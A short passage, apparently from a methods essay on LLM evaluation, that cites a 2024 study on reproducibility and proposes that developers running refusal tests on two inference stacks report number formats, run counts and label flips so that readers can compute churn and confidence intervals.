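Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, observed that few benchmark studies quantify their uncertainty, partly because repeated experiments take time and money. A developer that has already run a refusal test on two stacks could supply some of the missing information with almost no extra work by reporting the number format of each stack, the number of runs, and how many labels flipped in each direction. Readers could then calculate the churn, the shift and its interval.
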